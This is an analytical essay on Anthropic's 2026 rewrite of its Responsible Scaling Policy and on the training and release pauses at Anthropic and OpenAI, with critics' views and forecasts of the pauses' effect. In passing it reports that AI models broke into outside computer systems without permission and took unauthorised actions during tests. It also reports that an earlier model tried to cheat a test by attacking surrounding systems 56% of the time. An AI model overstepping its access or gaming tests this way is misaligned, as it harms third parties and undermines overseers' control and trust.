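Anthropic mainly argued that it cannot control the total risk by controlling its own. It said that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It had wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels, and said that making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet instead would have betrayed the spirit of the RSP.

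Anthropic also reported that tests had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not show this either, partly because more powerful models had been released by the time such studies finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but had little evidence to persuade anyone else. Meanwhile, the federal government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

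Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund, citing his account, report that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger enormous costs or a pause. This is probably the best argument for the rewrite, since a stopping rule does little good if it makes the people applying it reluctant to see the danger. In an honest Risk Report, the company can call a model dangerous without having to shut down its research. The incentive remains, though, because declaring a model highly capable still brings extra duties.

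Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objected that nothing now has to happen before a release: "You can just release things." That is slightly too strong, because the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant decisions, but no rule outside Appendix A requires the officer to refuse. Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of any commitment to stay physically able to pause, and feared that without such preparation Anthropic might not even consider pausing. He is probably only partly right, because a company can prepare without promising to, though it has less reason to spend money on preparation.

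Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk would never alarm governments as much as a pause. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also record a complaint that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. The opening page of version 2.2 gives this complaint some support.

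### Joseph's warning and his test of trust

Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 closely resembles Joseph's warning in 2024 that only careful developers would stop. Joseph used the warning to argue against pausing before there was evidence of danger, and he expected good evidence to persuade others to stop too. Anthropic later found that the evidence was ambiguous and governments were slow, and it used similar reasoning to argue against ever promising to pause alone.

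Joseph's test was that people should lose trust in Anthropic if it made a change that everyone thought was silly and that added risk. Anthropic easily passes the first part, since informed outsiders who disliked losing the pause still found its reasons respectable. It does less well on added risk, because it kept its existing protections but gave up a constraint that might have stopped it from building or releasing something more dangerous.

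Since the test requires both conditions, Anthropic passes it, but the test was too easy. A company that spends months on a rewrite will nearly always have reasons that some sensible people accept, and a promise to pause was valuable only if it would hold when there were sensible reasons to go on. Anthropic withdrew the promise before the time came to keep it, so the rewrite does not show that the company would have refused to pause. Joseph's colleagues were, however, willing to remove the rule through the proper channels, and he had given little reason to think they would not be.

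### Asking governments to set the pace

Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic really faced a collective action problem, it should be pushing harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic moved in that direction in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that transparency is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need to do more.

Anthropic still did not advocate a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he thought development now had to slow down, and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

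Anthropic had already added a related goal to its Roadmap in October. Its existing proposals focused on preventing the deployment of dangerous systems, but it now thought governments might have to act on the speed of development, in case automated research advanced faster than both safety work and the law. It promised to publish a proposal by 15 January 2027 or explain why it had decided not to.

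## The delays and pauses of 2026

In April 2026, about two months after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic chose not to put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The news site Claw Times reported that the company gave it only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding software flaws without human help. Nothing in version 3.0 of the RSP appears to have required this decision.

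The release pause lasted until June, when Anthropic released a safer version of the model. Even then, the company was being "deliberately more conservative", said Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic probably lost about two months of general sales, but restricting a release does not delay training. OpenAI also offered a security product only to selected partners that week, but it had started the underlying programme in February, so it was not simply copying Anthropic.

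### OpenAI's pause in August

During tests that summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies got into outside computer systems without permission.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to the RSP. Eleven days later it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI did not report any pause in pretraining.

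A written rule explains part of this. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Under OpenAI's framework, a worrying test result was enough to make the company delay Astra's release, which is much how Anthropic had meant version 1.0 of the RSP to work. The rule explains the training pause less well. OpenAI paused training after the break-in by its own models, which did not involve Astra, and it described its new precautions as going beyond the existing framework.

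OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experimental ones. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. It published some evidence for this, including one set of tests that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. An earlier model tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

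OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Lost sales are harder to estimate because OpenAI had set no launch date for Astra (The Next Web, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*), but they were probably small. Astra was on the market by 11 September, and people were using it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

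Staff may have had some influence. Several senior safety people had recently left OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported an argument by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Joseph had relied on employees to restrain Anthropic by refusing to break its policy. The threat of departures may have restrained OpenAI in a similar way, even though its staff had no such policy to enforce.

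### Anthropic's pause, disclosed in September

Four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But around 1 September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* gives a narrower account. Anthropic had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for unreleased models. It had also paused outside tests of those models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own tests. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time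 of the announcement, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

The company said it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. By then the RSP had no general rule that could have required a pause. Some of the restrictions were probably already in force in mid-August, when Anthropic was saying it did not need to pause. They did not quite contradict that statement, since Anthropic could pause some environments without stopping all work on its best models. But outsiders who took the statement at face value would have misunderstood what the company was doing.

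Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy since April, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

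### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In September Amodei had argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had come to this view over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In the second essay, published on 30 November, he proposed legislation and listed what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

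News reports ran some of these steps together. Johnson described the six-week delay as a delay to the latest model's release, and the headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, made the same mistake. In the essay itself, the six weeks apply only to pretraining. Anthropic took five separate steps:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.
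- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which pushed back some launches. Amodei gave no end date for this in the passage Johnson quotes.
- It delayed full internal use of one frontier model, limiting what staff could do with it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
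- It will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the wait may grow longer.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The reasoning is close to that of version 1.0, except that Anthropic was now free to choose both the standard and the length of the wait.

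Appendix A of the current policy might have required a delay, because Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. But the requirement would have applied only if there was good evidence that Anthropic had a clear lead or that all its rivals were being careful. A clear lead would have been hard to show. Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Amodei presented all the steps as voluntary and hoped to formalise them over time.

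### Commercial pressure

Anthropic had been a public company for eleven days. Its share offering on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, and gave it outside shareholders who could sell if it delayed a model. But the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported, and closed up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

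This counts against the idea that investors will immediately punish any pause. It is only weak evidence that they approved of this one, because other news may have moved the price. Over the weekend, people in the industry had been sharing rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors who believed them might have bought the shares despite the pause.

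The delay also required little short-term sacrifice from shareholders. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and had not yet begun pretraining the next one. The pause in general releases probably threatened revenue sooner, but Amodei expected to end it once the classifiers improved. In Wiblin's scenario, the pause has no clear end and customers leave for better models elsewhere. A first-day rise in the share price is not evidence of how investors would react to that.

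Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed only in part. He thought the company sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes did not, and that in other cases circumstances had forced its decision. The 2026 cases are similarly mixed. Anthropic could hardly have carried on unchanged after the summer's incidents, but it had more choice about the pretraining delay.

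### How much six weeks buys

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He has a point if the delay is measured against Anthropic's lead. If its nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half of that lead.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The median estimate was two to three days, which the group thought slightly too low. The 42-day delay would set capabilities back by much less than 42 days because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can keep looking for better methods while pretraining waits and use them when it starts.

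The 14-day wait mattered more in the group's estimates, provided that Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The median estimate was a delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The group estimated that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these figures are highly uncertain, since they are midpoints of wide ranges and depend on a model of something that has never happened.

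These estimates do not refute Amodei, because a delay can be expensive for a company and still barely delay the arrival of dangerous AI. The six weeks were for improving the security and alignment of one model, and he did not present them mainly as a way to postpone dangerous AI. Whether they were worth it depends on how much Anthropic improves the model's security and alignment by January.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a general halt. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible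 without losing the race. If the group is right, even a much longer pause by Anthropic alone would not be enough, and its main value would be persuading others.

Other critics doubted that the pause was real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to move its time and computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone at the company would expose such a trick. A third said that transferring researchers was also a real sacrifice.

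A gap in the training schedule could explain the six weeks, but a company would not normally use such a gap to move more than 100 people, including senior leaders, off the work that makes its products better. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule to settle the question about pretraining. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed, with access similar to an employee's, might be able to check it.

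### Whether rivals followed

Joseph had hoped that Anthropic's example would influence other companies, and Amodei described one way it does. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that Anthropic has more influence when it is in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thought this a bad trade-off because he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

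OpenAI was the first to announce a pause in 2026, and both it and Anthropic were reacting to incidents involving their own models, so the order of events does not show Anthropic leading the others into a pause. Joseph's other prediction, that companies would act once the danger was tangible, was more accurate. But he had hoped that tests would provide the evidence before anything went wrong, and of the summer's pauses, only the delay to Astra's release clearly happened that way.

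In late July, meanwhile, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to back an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories acknowledged no single company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of pausing voluntarily together with rivals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he publicly supported pacing after Amodei's first essay and said it would be worth it.

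Anthropic has had more success in spreading the use of embedded evaluators, which is less demanding than a pause. It committed to them in September, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* and supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Proposing common standards is much easier than delaying a training run, and less than a week later it was too early to judge whether competitors would match Anthropic's delay.

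Amodei asked Congress to require the waiting period, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and wanted the government to be able to block both releases and internal training. He considered two ways to slow the industry as a whole. One was to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland's group prefers. Amodei was more enthusiastic about the other, which would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain danger thresholds until their safeguards had caught up. He argued that this would reward companies for building safer technology, as Joseph had said the RSP would. Anthropic had accepted much the same condition for itself in version 1.0 of the RSP, whatever its rivals did.
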